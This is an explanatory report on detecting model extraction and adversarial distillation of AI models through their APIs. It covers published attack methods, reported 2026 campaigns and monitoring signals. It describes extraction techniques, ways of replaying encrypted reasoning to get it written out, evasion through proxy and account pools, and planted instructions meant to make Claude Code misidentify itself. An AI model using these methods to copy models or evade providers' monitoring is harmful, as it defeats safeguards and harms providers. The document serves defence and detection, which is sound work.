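# Tools for detecting model extraction and unusual query traffic against AI services

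## What model extraction is and why it shows up in query traffic

Model extraction means copying an AI model by using its answers. An attacker sends the model a large number of inputs, records the answers, and uses the pairs to build a second model that behaves like the first. The original model file never leaves its owner's computers. *Model Extraction*, a short reference entry from the American research institute RAND, calls the copy a clone or surrogate model. People want a copy to sell as an imitation, at a fraction of the original's development cost, and to search for weaknesses before attacking the original.

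This kind of copying is possible because of how companies sell AI. A provider usually keeps the model on its own servers and gives customers access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends a request, such as a photograph to classify or a question to answer, and the servers return the model's output, normally for a fee. The provider keeps the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine every answer, but anyone who pays can collect pairs of questions and good answers, which are the data needed to train another model.

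Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls the model that produces the training data the teacher and the model that learns from it the student, which are the field's standard terms. Much distillation is routine business. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, mentions that the image-model company Black Forest Labs distilled its premium model into smaller ones, and that OpenAI offers customers tools for making custom versions of its models.

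Adversarial distillation is distillation without the provider's permission, and it is the main form of extraction for language models. CNAS reserves the term for copying on behalf of foreign adversaries, while the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry association of AI developers, applies it to copying that involves covert access and broken terms of use, whatever the copier's nationality. The wider meaning is more useful to a provider watching its own traffic, since a domestic competitor's queries would look much like a foreign adversary's.

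### One extraction from start to finish

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked several kinds of model. One of their smaller experiments shows the whole procedure. The target was a neural network with 2,225 parameters that the researchers had trained themselves on a public table of 48,842 personal records. It used the other columns to predict which of five racial categories a person belonged to.

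The researchers first sent the network random inputs. No query depended on the answer to an earlier one, so an attacker could have submitted them all in a single batch. For each input, the researchers recorded the five probabilities the network returned, one per category. They then trained a surrogate of the same type by gradient descent, which makes repeated small corrections to the parameters, until its probabilities came close to the recorded ones.

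Finally they measured how often the two models picked the same category, both on real records held back from training and on random inputs spread over everything the network could accept. With 1,112 queries, half the number of parameters, the models agreed on 98.2% of the real records and 94.3% of the random inputs. With 11,125 queries, agreement rose to 99.96% and 99.99%, and the fitting took about a minute and a half on a laptop.

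The number of queries needed here depends on the size of the model, not on how much data the owner collected to train it. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a customer who pays for a few thousand queries can therefore copy the model of a provider that relies on query fees to recover its training costs.

### Three goals and the queries they need

Some attackers want the parameters themselves, which they can recover from simple models by solving equations. A logistic regression computes a weighted sum of an input's d features and turns it into a probability, f(x) = σ(w·x + β), where σ is a fixed and reversible function. Reversing σ on each answer gives a linear equation in the unknown weights w and constant β. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to recover the model completely. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most in their experiments.

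They repeated the exercise on two commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Extracting two logistic regressions from Amazon's service took 650 and 1,485 queries, and extracting two decision trees from BigML took 1,150 and 4,013. A tree has no smooth equation to solve, so the researchers used the confidence value in each answer to identify the branch an input had reached. They then varied the input one feature at a time to find where that branch ended. This produces long runs of nearly identical queries, which few ordinary customers would send.

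Exact copying gets much harder with bigger networks, and for a common type of network, queries alone can't recover the exact weights. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, noted that doubling the weights going into a neuron in such a network and halving the weights coming out leaves every answer unchanged, so no set of queries can distinguish the two versions.

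*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), the best-known result for language models, shows how to extract a single layer. Before a language model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes an internal list of h numbers. The layer multiplies this list by a matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h; in one version of Meta's LLaMA, for instance, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 entries. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only h independent directions, however many prompts an attacker sends. Once the attacker has collected more than h of these lists, standard linear algebra gives the value of h and, up to an unknown linear transformation, the matrix.

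The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned the full list of scores. Some did return log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias that made chosen tokens more likely. The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five beside a fixed reference token, then calculated the four scores relative to it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens requires 25,000 queries per prompt, and recovering the matrix takes at least h prompts.

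Recovering the last layer of ada, a small OpenAI model, took fewer than 20 million queries and cost about $4. For one version of gpt-3.5-turbo, Carlini and colleagues recovered only the value of h, for $200. They estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 but did not attempt it. OpenAI, which had given permission for the attack, and Google both changed their APIs afterwards to block it or make it more expensive. The researchers saw no obvious way to recover more than the last layer and no immediate practical use for that layer. The result is good evidence that minor API options can leak parameters, but it gives little reason to think that anyone could copy a whole language model this way.

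An attacker can copy a classifier's decisions without obtaining its parameters. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two goals for such a copy. A high-fidelity copy gives the same labels as the original, including its mistakes, on whatever inputs the attacker cares about. A high-accuracy copy only has to perform the task well, which is easier to achieve. Fidelity matters to an attacker who plans to fool the original, because an input that fools a faithful copy is more likely to fool the original too.

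The number of queries depends heavily on what the API returns. When Tramèr and colleagues used only labels, without probabilities, they still matched their targets on more than 99% of possible inputs for many types of model, but some of those attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. Jagielski and colleagues constructed a family of networks that nobody could feasibly copy perfectly. The output of these networks is zero except on a tiny region of the input space. For 8-bit images, an attacker might need on the order of 256^k queries to find that region, where k grows with the width of the network. These are contrived worst cases, and real attackers mostly settle for agreement on realistic inputs.

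Realistic inputs also make each extraction query look like one a customer might send. To copy an image classifier trained on a billion private images, Jagielski and colleagues drew their queries from a public collection of 1.3 million photographs, rather than using random vectors like those of 2016.

An attacker who targets a language model usually wants to make another model better at a skill, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, without needing it to reproduce the original's every sentence. The attacker sends prompts that exercise the skill and trains the other model on the replies. CNAS and the Frontier Model Forum describe several kinds of request used for this. The attacker may ask for worked solutions, have the targeted model grade another model's answers and explain the marks, or have it filter errors out of a training set. Many requests are meant to elicit protected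 reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer and that providers generally withhold.

There is no formula like d + 1 for how many exchanges this takes. RAND mentions thousands of input-output pairs for a copycat language model. At the high end, CNAS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, totaled 6.4 billion tokens. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported campaigns by three companies that totaled over 16 million exchanges, though the companies may have needed far fewer.

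### Why one query says little

Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt from those campaigns. In it, the user tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and give insights grounded in real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Any office worker might write that, but the company became suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations tens of thousands of times, all directed at the same narrow skill.

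A single query is weak evidence of model extraction because published extraction methods take their inputs from encyclopedia-style text, reading-comprehension questions or medical questions, and many legitimate requests come from the same sources. An attack does change the mix of queries, so in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) judge a traffic window, a batch of queries that may come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service over a short period. They write the content of a window under attack as (1 − ρ)P_b + ρP_a, where P_b is the distribution of benign queries, P_a is the distribution of the attacker's queries, and ρ is the attacker's share. In a window of 1,500 queries with ρ = 0.05, 75 belong to the attacker. Each of the 75 can look ordinary, but together they may shift the window's topics or phrasing away from what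 benign customers normally send.

Attacks on parameters can be more conspicuous. A customer who submits the same short prompt thousands of times, biasing four different tokens each time, is hard to mistake for an ordinary user. A single such request proves little, since developers also use the bias option to keep a model's output within a required format. Carlini and colleagues considered capping the number of biased queries per prompt and observed that the provider would then have to keep a record across all users, because an attacker could otherwise spread the queries over many accounts.

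Looking at many queries together creates a different problem, because permitted work also comes in bulk. A company that evaluates models may send thousands of test questions in one fixed template. A retailer may have a model label its entire catalogue. A customer with a distillation agreement does the same thing as an unauthorised distiller. The Frontier Model Forum says people also use every method it lists for benign reasons, which it regards as a significant technical obstacle to detection.

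In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged the campaigns they found to be breaches of their terms of service because the purpose was to train competing models. The text of a request usually doesn't show its purpose or whether the sender had permission. A detector can establish that a window of traffic resembles extraction, but the provider then has to find out who sent it and what they had agreed to.

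### Other traffic that the same tools catch

Monitoring for extraction also turns up people with other aims. Someone may have stolen an API key, the secret string that identifies a paying account, and be running queries at the account owner's expense. The likely sign is a change in the account's usual activity, such as requests from a new country or of a new kind. A proxy reseller sells access through accounts it controls, so the provider never learns who the end users are. Scrapers collect a service's output in bulk for the content itself, not to train a model. In a resource exhaustion attack, someone sends requests that take a lot of computation to answer, in order to slow the service down or run up its owner's bill.

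CNAS sorts the available evidence into what the requester asks for, who the requester is, where the request comes from, and how the requester behaves over time. Extraction can leave traces in all four. A thief who only wants free use of a chatbot may ask ordinary questions, so checking query content would miss the theft, but checking location or volume might find it.

Of these, resale overlaps most with extraction. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on Chinese companies' copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes a grey market of proxies and teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions. It advises providers to compare each account's usage with its subscription and to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage. Neither check depends on what the queries are about, so both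 could also expose a stolen key in heavy use.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

Four terms come up whenever someone evaluates a detector, and an invented example can define them. Suppose a provider runs a detector over 1,000 traffic windows and later establishes that 20 contained extraction.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Benign | 49 | 931 | 980 |
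| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attack windows that the detector flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign windows that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all windows that contain an attack, 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Because the base rate is so low, 49 of the 67 alarms are false even though the FPR is only 5%.

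Calibrating a detector means choosing the score at which it raises an alarm, using traffic the provider already knows to be benign or malicious. Liu and colleagues calibrate on benign traffic alone because, they point out, defenders typically have plenty of past benign traffic and no labelled attacks. They compare batches of benign queries with one another and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the resulting scores, so one in twenty benign comparisons scores above it. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but probably miss more attacks. Calibrating on benign traffic limits the false positive rate as long as customers keep behaving as they did when the provider collected the sample. To estimate the true positive rate, the provider also needs examples of attacks, real or simulated.

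## What reported extraction campaigns looked like

Most of what outsiders know about real extraction from language models comes from the companies that were targeted. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported attempts in February 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI published further cases in September. Defenders can learn a good deal from these reports about what a detector has to catch. But each company counted the traffic on its own servers, decided for itself who had sent it, and published little raw data.

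### The first disclosures, February 2026

Anthropic attributed the 16 million exchanges to three Chinese AI companies: over 150,000 to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, and over 13 million to MiniMax. The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its model, Claude, in China, so the companies had to disguise their locations.

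DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest. Its accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, or spreading work so that no single account carries too much. Some prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind the answer and write it out step by step. Others asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric. Developers can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that score well. DeepSeek also asked for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects.

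Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude by several routes, which made it harder to recognise the traffic as one operation. Its prompts covered coding, data analysis, computer vision and tool use, in which the model operates other software. Later it focused more narrowly on trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

MiniMax targeted coding and tool use, and Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many legitimate customers also try a new model on its first day, so a large group of supposedly unrelated accounts switching together would be a more telling sign.

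Much of this traffic came through proxy resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction queries with other customers' unrelated requests. New accounts replaced banned ones within hours, according to Just Security.

The attack Google disclosed on its Gemini model involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare, so it was closer in size to DeepSeek's campaign than to MiniMax's. According to Mahmood, OpenAI made its accusations in a February 12 memo to the House Select Committee on China. Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw the memo for Reuters, reported that OpenAI had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees finding ways around its access restrictions and reaching its models through third-party routers, which forward requests and can hide their origin. Caixin Global's (2026) summary of the memo says most of the hostile activity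 came from China and a little from Russia.

### The campaigns of spring and summer

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers seven Chinese companies and much larger volumes. The largest campaign was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts were sending nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Alibaba's software added the same prompt to every request, which made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before its final answer. Alibaba then used the transcripts to train its Qwen models.

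Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts that had used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Using the same prompt throughout the campaign was a weakness, because an analyst who finds the prompt in one account can search for it in every other account.

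Moonshot and DeepSeek used a method that is harder to spot, forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude and passing its answers off as the work of their own models. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek checked incoming requests for text that identified certain coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and relayed a selection of those requests. Xiaomi used a similar method but stored its users' sessions first and replayed them through Claude later. Most of that traffic began when a free trial of Xiaomi's model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi had run the trial to collect material.

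The people who wrote these questions wanted answers and didn't know they were helping to train anything. A detector that compares the wording or topics of queries with normal use would therefore find little unusual in the relayed requests themselves. Detection would have to rely on how the accounts behaved, or on the extra prompts the companies used to extract Claude's reasoning.

SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A company that buys transcripts doesn't have to query the model itself, so the provider can only act against the reseller that logged the conversations. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company. The reseller offered OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but none of MiniMax's, and Anthropic inferred that its purpose was to collect users' conversations with the models.

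*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a market in which Chinese customers of these resellers pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price for Claude. The resellers can afford this partly because they collect free sign-up credits in bulk and sell their customers' logs to model developers. The customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. So a provider that uncovers a reseller's network has found a breach of its terms, but it can't assume that everyone in it is copying the model.

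### Replayed reasoning

Several of the 2026 campaigns targeted protected reasoning, and two companies described the same method for getting it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the provider encrypts the model's reasoning and sends the encrypted block to the customer's program, which returns it with the next request so the provider doesn't have to store it. This design lets an attacker copy the block into a different conversation and ask the model there to write out the reasoning.

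Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek ran extraction campaigns against Claude. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on September 30, describes similar requests to OpenAI's models. OpenAI emphasised that nobody had broken its encryption or got into stored conversations.

OpenAI saw the activity begin at low volume on July 1. On July 24 and 25, it observed 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that fitted an extraction pattern, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. By searching for the prompt pattern, OpenAI then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, over three times as many as in the two-day spike. It had shut the operation down by July 28.

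Attackers also tested their methods before using them in bulk. Anthropic described one case, without naming the company, in which an attacker sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude or its safeguards rejected the great majority. The attacker then built a larger campaign on the few techniques that worked. Such a test gives the provider a chance to react early, since few ordinary customers would try thousands of ways to obtain the same forbidden output.

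The table below lists the campaigns for which the companies published counts and described the traffic. The figures in the last row are OpenAI's and the rest are Anthropic's.

| Campaign | Scale | Target | Traffic pattern | How the company found or attributed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported February | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading of answers | Identical patterns, coordinated timing, shared payment methods | Request metadata that led to individual researchers |
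| Moonshot, reported February | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Hundreds of varied accounts on several access routes | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax, reported February | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Nearly half the traffic moved to a new model in 24 hours | Metadata, infrastructure, timing against the public product roadmap |
| Xiaomi, March–April | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Training data from coding sessions | Replayed sessions of its own users | No case-specific method given |
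| Alibaba, May–July | Over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering | One fixed prompt in every request; a second pool of accounts after a ban | No case-specific method given |
| Moonshot, May–July | Over 23 million | Reasoning | Relayed customer requests, replayed reasoning | No case-specific method given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), June–July | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | Reasoning, grading of answers | Rotation through 273 accounts; captured reasoning sent back for cleaning | No case-specific method given |
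| DeepSeek, July | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Reasoning | Relayed requests from users of coding tools, replayed reasoning | No case-specific method given |
| Unknown number of actors, July | 16,000 requests in two days; over 15,000 users in the wider cluster | Protected reasoning | Encrypted reasoning copied between conversations | Matching prompt patterns |

Dividing requests by accounts gives a rough idea of how busy each account was. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 850 exchanges a day at the peak. Xiaomi's averaged about 13 a day, Moonshot's relay accounts between five and six, and the users in OpenAI's July spike about two. Some accounts were surely much busier than others, but a per-account request limit strict enough to stop most of this traffic would also stop a great many ordinary customers.

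### How good the evidence is

A provider can count the requests that a group of accounts sent, but it has to infer whether one company controlled all those accounts and whether that company used the answers for training.

Anthropic claimed high confidence in its attributions for the February cases, citing IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Metadata that leads to a named researcher would be strong evidence if outsiders could see it. The match between MiniMax's traffic and its product roadmap is weaker evidence on its own, because many companies were preparing coding models at the time.

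The September report gives less of the reasoning behind each attribution. Anthropic says in general terms that it searches metadata for signs of proxy networks, tries to connect the accounts to an organisation, and runs classifiers built to recognise extraction. Some details suggest that it also had better evidence. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. If engineers do that kind of work through the model they are copying, their requests may reveal the purpose of the operation to the provider. That would explain how Anthropic can say which versions of Qwen the Alibaba transcripts helped to train, though nobody outside the company can check.

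Shared networks make it difficult to divide the totals among companies. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic must have had some way of separating the three companies' requests, which it didn't explain.

The totals also include requests with different purposes, so the 151 million exchanges were not all training examples. Moonshot used Claude's answers to serve customers, saving an unstated share of them. Alibaba used Claude for ordinary engineering and research as well as for distillation. Anthropic gives a partial breakdown for Zhipu, whose tool for cleaning up extracted reasoning processed 770,609 of more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June.

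Anthropic's June and September counts of Alibaba's exchanges can be reconciled. In June, Anthropic told American lawmakers that Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, Uren reported. The September count of exchanges, which covers May to July, is five times as high. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million exchanges came in the eight weeks after June 5, or about 2.2 million a day, which is below the reported peak. The numbers of accounts are harder to reconcile, because the September report gives the size of the first pool of accounts but not the second.

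OpenAI has published less than Anthropic. It attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to individuals associated with Moonshot and said it was unclear whether everyone involved belonged to a single operation. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no technical evidence for the link. When he asked for more, it declined for security reasons. Tom's Hardware pointed out that OpenAI also didn't disclose how many attempts succeeded, which models they targeted or how many of the users were connected to Moonshot.

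Outside researchers have independently shown that the technique works. In early July they tested OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models and found that a weaker model would write out a stronger model's encrypted reasoning in plain text. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses they reported. The attack was therefore feasible when OpenAI says it happened, which makes its account more believable but does not show who was responsible. The researchers were running their tests at about the time OpenAI first noticed low-volume activity, so a detector that looked only at the requests could have mistaken their tests for part of the campaign, though nothing published suggests that this happened.

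No court appears to have weighed the evidence for these campaigns, based on the published record. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither Chinese nor American law has a clear, usable definition of distillation. A lawsuit would probably have forced the companies to show more of their evidence.

### The government advisory

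The NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory on September 8, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their list partly matches the one in Anthropic's September report, which omits StepFun but includes Xiaomi and SenseTime.

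The agencies describe behaviour that the companies' reports omit or barely mention. When a provider blocks one route, the attackers' software automatically switches to another. The attackers also check the quality of the answers to find out whether the provider has begun to degrade them. MiniMax inserted instructions meant to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

The dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. It also includes Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, a month after R1. DeepSeek did release updated versions of both R1 and V3 later in 2025, so the agencies may have meant those, or may have combined several periods. The error doesn't clear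 DeepSeek, but it makes the advisory unreliable on which model DeepSeek copied and when.

The entry for Moonshot has problems too. One of the models listed is gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so Moonshot could have trained on its outputs without querying OpenAI. The agencies also state that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic, reporting in the same month, described Moonshot's targets as mostly Opus models and said that only one of its distillation cases had involved Fable. That case was Zhipu's, and Zhipu gave up on Fable after the model's safeguards interfered. The two public accounts conflict, though the agencies may have had information that Anthropic lacked or chose not to publish.

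The government's advisory probably draws partly on the same logs as the companies' own reports, so its agreement with them is weaker confirmation than an independent finding would be. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, and Caixin Global described OpenAI and Anthropic as strong supporters of the investigation.

### Denials, and the argument over how much it mattered

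The Chinese government has rejected the accusations. Its embassy called similar claims in an April White House memo "pure slander," PC Gamer reported. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the September advisory's claims groundless and told Washington to stop, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). In July, before the detailed September reports, Moonshot denied that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

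Even if every attribution is right, that doesn't show how much the copying helped. NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement." They argue that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. CNAS (2026) is concerned that Chinese developers who distil each new American model keep the gains just as AI systems may be starting to speed up AI research. Anthropic said its own experiments had produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gave no figures.

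Based on the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, Claude's answers could have made only a small contribution to a model like R1, unless those answers were unusually valuable. The exchanges would have had to average more than 40,000 tokens each to supply all 6.4 billion tokens in Epoch AI's estimate for R1. However, DeepSeek could also have obtained data from other companies' models, and its reported traffic in July 2026 was about 80 times as large.

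Sokhansanj (2026) argued in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models. In July, Nvidia published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that urged policymakers not to confuse a normal development method with unauthorised data collection. Caixin Global presented the letter as evidence of a split within the American industry. Both sides have a financial interest in the dispute. Nvidia sells the chips that American export controls restrict. Anthropic supports those controls, and in February it argued that the Chinese progress that seemed to prove the controls useless had depended on distillation.

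The best outside evidence so far comes from Kimi K3's own output. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI* describes a study in which K3, given a small fragment of Claude's reasoning, continued it in Claude's style and vocabulary. K3 also reproduced passages of Claude's reasoning far more readily than comparable open models did. These results are hard to explain unless text from Claude got into K3's training data, though Moonshot could have bought that text from a reseller. They don't show how good K3 would have been without it.

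## Collecting usage records and linking accounts that act together

A provider already collects most of the records a detector needs, because billing requires knowing who sent each request and how long the answer was. The extra work is keeping those records in a form that can be compared across accounts. The table gives an innocent explanation for each suspicious pattern in them.

| Record | What it can reveal | Innocent explanation |
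|---|---|---|
| Account and sign-up details | A burst of new accounts with similar names or disposable email addresses | A teacher signs up a class |
| API key | A change in how one key behaves while the rest of the account stays the same | A developer moves the key to a new program |
| Payment method | One card behind many accounts | A company pays for its staff |
| Network address | Many accounts on one server, or one account on many addresses | Office networks, people who travel |
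| Client software | The same unusual program or version across accounts | A popular free tool |
| Time of each request | Activity day and night, or accounts that start and stop together | Scheduled jobs |
| Token counts, in and out | Total volume, very long answers | Long documents, coding agents |
| Requested output options | Log-probabilities, biases on chosen tokens | A program that needs a fixed format |
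| Prompt, or its embedding | The same wording or narrow topic across accounts | A template that thousands of people copy |

A single record, such as a token count, can prove little. Team Cymru, a threat-intelligence company, watched 17 resellers' servers send about 81 GB to Anthropic's API and receive about 1.4 GB back, according to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026). Distillers want long answers, but traffic that is mostly input doesn't rule out distillation. Coding agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, often resend the whole conversation at every step, so a distiller collecting coding sessions would produce the same lopsided traffic as a programmer. Team Cymru couldn't read the prompts and didn't claim to know whether the traffic came from programmers or distillers.

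### What to judge: a request, an account, a group or the whole service

To stop an answer before it is sent, a provider must judge the individual request, but this works only when the request is suspicious in itself. Judging accounts lets the provider compare a customer's current usage with last month's. Some patterns appear only across the whole service, such as when an operator divides an attack on a model's parameters among many users.

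The whole service is usually too large a unit for detecting distillation. If a service handles 100 million requests a day and an attacker sends 530,000 of them, the attacker's share ρ is about 0.005, a tenth of the share in Liu and colleagues' example. A window of 1,500 requests would then contain only about eight from the attacker.

Grouping the right accounts makes a weak signal much stronger. Suppose ordinary accounts devote an average of 10% of their requests to a certain kind of coding problem, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and an attacker's accounts devote 25%. One such account is only one standard deviation above average, which is unremarkable. The average over 100 unrelated accounts varies much less, with a standard deviation of 15/√100 = 1.5 points, so a group of 100 that averages 25% is ten standard deviations above average. But the provider first has to know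 which 100 accounts belong together, and a software company with 100 accounts would stand out just as far, because its employees' accounts are also related.

### Signals from a single account

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend in their September advisory that providers compare usage with the subscription, which requires putting both in the same unit. A provider can calculate what a subscriber's tokens would have cost through the API, where customers pay per token, and divide that by the flat monthly fee the subscriber pays for an allowance. The ratio matters because resellers turn subscriptions into API access. Most of the resellers' servers in Team Cymru's scan were running sub2api, a program with a component that does this. A subscription shared by a dozen people will tend to run near its allowance all month, but so will one used by a single enthusiast with a coding agent.

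The provider can also measure the hours from sign-up to the first time an account hits its limit and compare them with other accounts on the same plan. Most people try a service before they rely on it. A replacement account in a reseller's pool has work waiting from the first minute, but so does the account of a company that has just moved a finished product from a competitor.

The advisory also mentions round-the-clock activity and accounts in use from several network addresses, according to the security news site CyberInsider. The longest quiet gap in each day is a convenient measure of round-the-clock use. People sleep, so a consumer account that goes a week without a gap of more than an hour is probably running software or serving several people. The same pattern on an API key means very little, since companies run software all night. People with phones also commonly use several addresses,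 so two distant addresses in use at the same moment would be better evidence of sharing.

An attacker can avoid all of these checks, but must then accept a slower campaign or run more accounts. Leaving an account idle for eight hours a night cuts its possible output by a third, and a slow start delays full output by days.

### Comparing a key with its own past

A stolen API key is easier to catch than an extraction account, because the real owner has left a history to compare with. The usual method keeps a baseline for each measure of activity, meaning its average μ and standard deviation σ over some past period, and scores each new value x by how far it deviates:

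z = (x − μ) / σ

Suppose a company uses an API key to sort invoices. It sends an average of 1,200 requests per working day, with a standard deviation of 150, and an average of 4 between midnight and six, with a standard deviation of 3. A thief then starts sending 240 requests a day with the same key, 160 of them at night. The daily total rises to 1,440, which is 1.6 standard deviations above average and might occur in a busy week. The night-time count rises to 164, which is 53 standard deviations above average.

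Using more measures catches more thefts but also raises more false alarms. If a measure follows the bell curve, it exceeds a score of 3 (three standard deviations above the mean) by chance about 0.13% of the time. With ten independent measures, about 1.3% of innocent accounts would exceed 3 on at least one measure each day, which is about 1,300 accounts out of 100,000. Real usage has more extreme days than the bell curve predicts, so a provider should set its thresholds from past data.

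In its September report, Anthropic described criminals who stole AI keys from the software vendors of companies they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic didn't explain how it found out. Three weeks of misuse is enough to distort a carelessly maintained baseline. If the invoice company's provider recalculates μ and σ every day from the previous 28 days, then after three weeks the thief's traffic has raised the night-time average to 124 and the standard deviation to about 69, so the same 164 requests now score 0.6. To prevent this, a provider can leave suspicious days out of the calculation and keep an older baseline alongside the recent one. However, a customer whose business has grown will then keep setting off alarms until somebody approves the change.

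Unused keys need a separate rule because their baseline and standard deviation are both zero, so the formula doesn't work. Any use after a long period of inactivity is reason enough to ask the owner about it. MITRE's *Valid Accounts*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, mentions intruders who take over the accounts of people who have left an organisation.

A leaked key can quickly spread to many users. BestHub's *What We Found in 428 AI Relay Services*, a summary of a study of resellers, describes how researchers set up their own relay, a server that passes customers' requests on to a model, and deliberately leaked its key on Chinese forums and Telegram groups. Within days, at least seven other relays were using the key. If keys issued by model providers spread the same way, the owner's account would show new addresses, languages and client programs all at once. Anthropic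 says resellers use stolen keys belonging to legitimate companies, so investigating one theft may lead to a pool of accounts.

The method fails for an account opened to extract a model, because extraction is its normal behaviour from the first day and it never deviates from its own baseline. The provider can compare the account with similar ones instead, but that only helps if it behaves differently from them.

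### Why limits on each account fail

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from 24,000 accounts, an average of about 667 per account. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but each account would have averaged about 22 exchanges a day over 30 days, or about seven a day over 90. An office worker could easily send a chatbot 22 messages in a morning.

An attacker who wants N exchanges in T days, with a limit of L per account per day, needs at least N/(L × T) accounts. Collecting 16 million exchanges in 30 days under a limit of 100 a day takes 5,334 accounts, far fewer than the 24,000 the companies had. With that many accounts, even a limit of 20 a day would have lengthened a 30-day campaign to only a little over 33 days.

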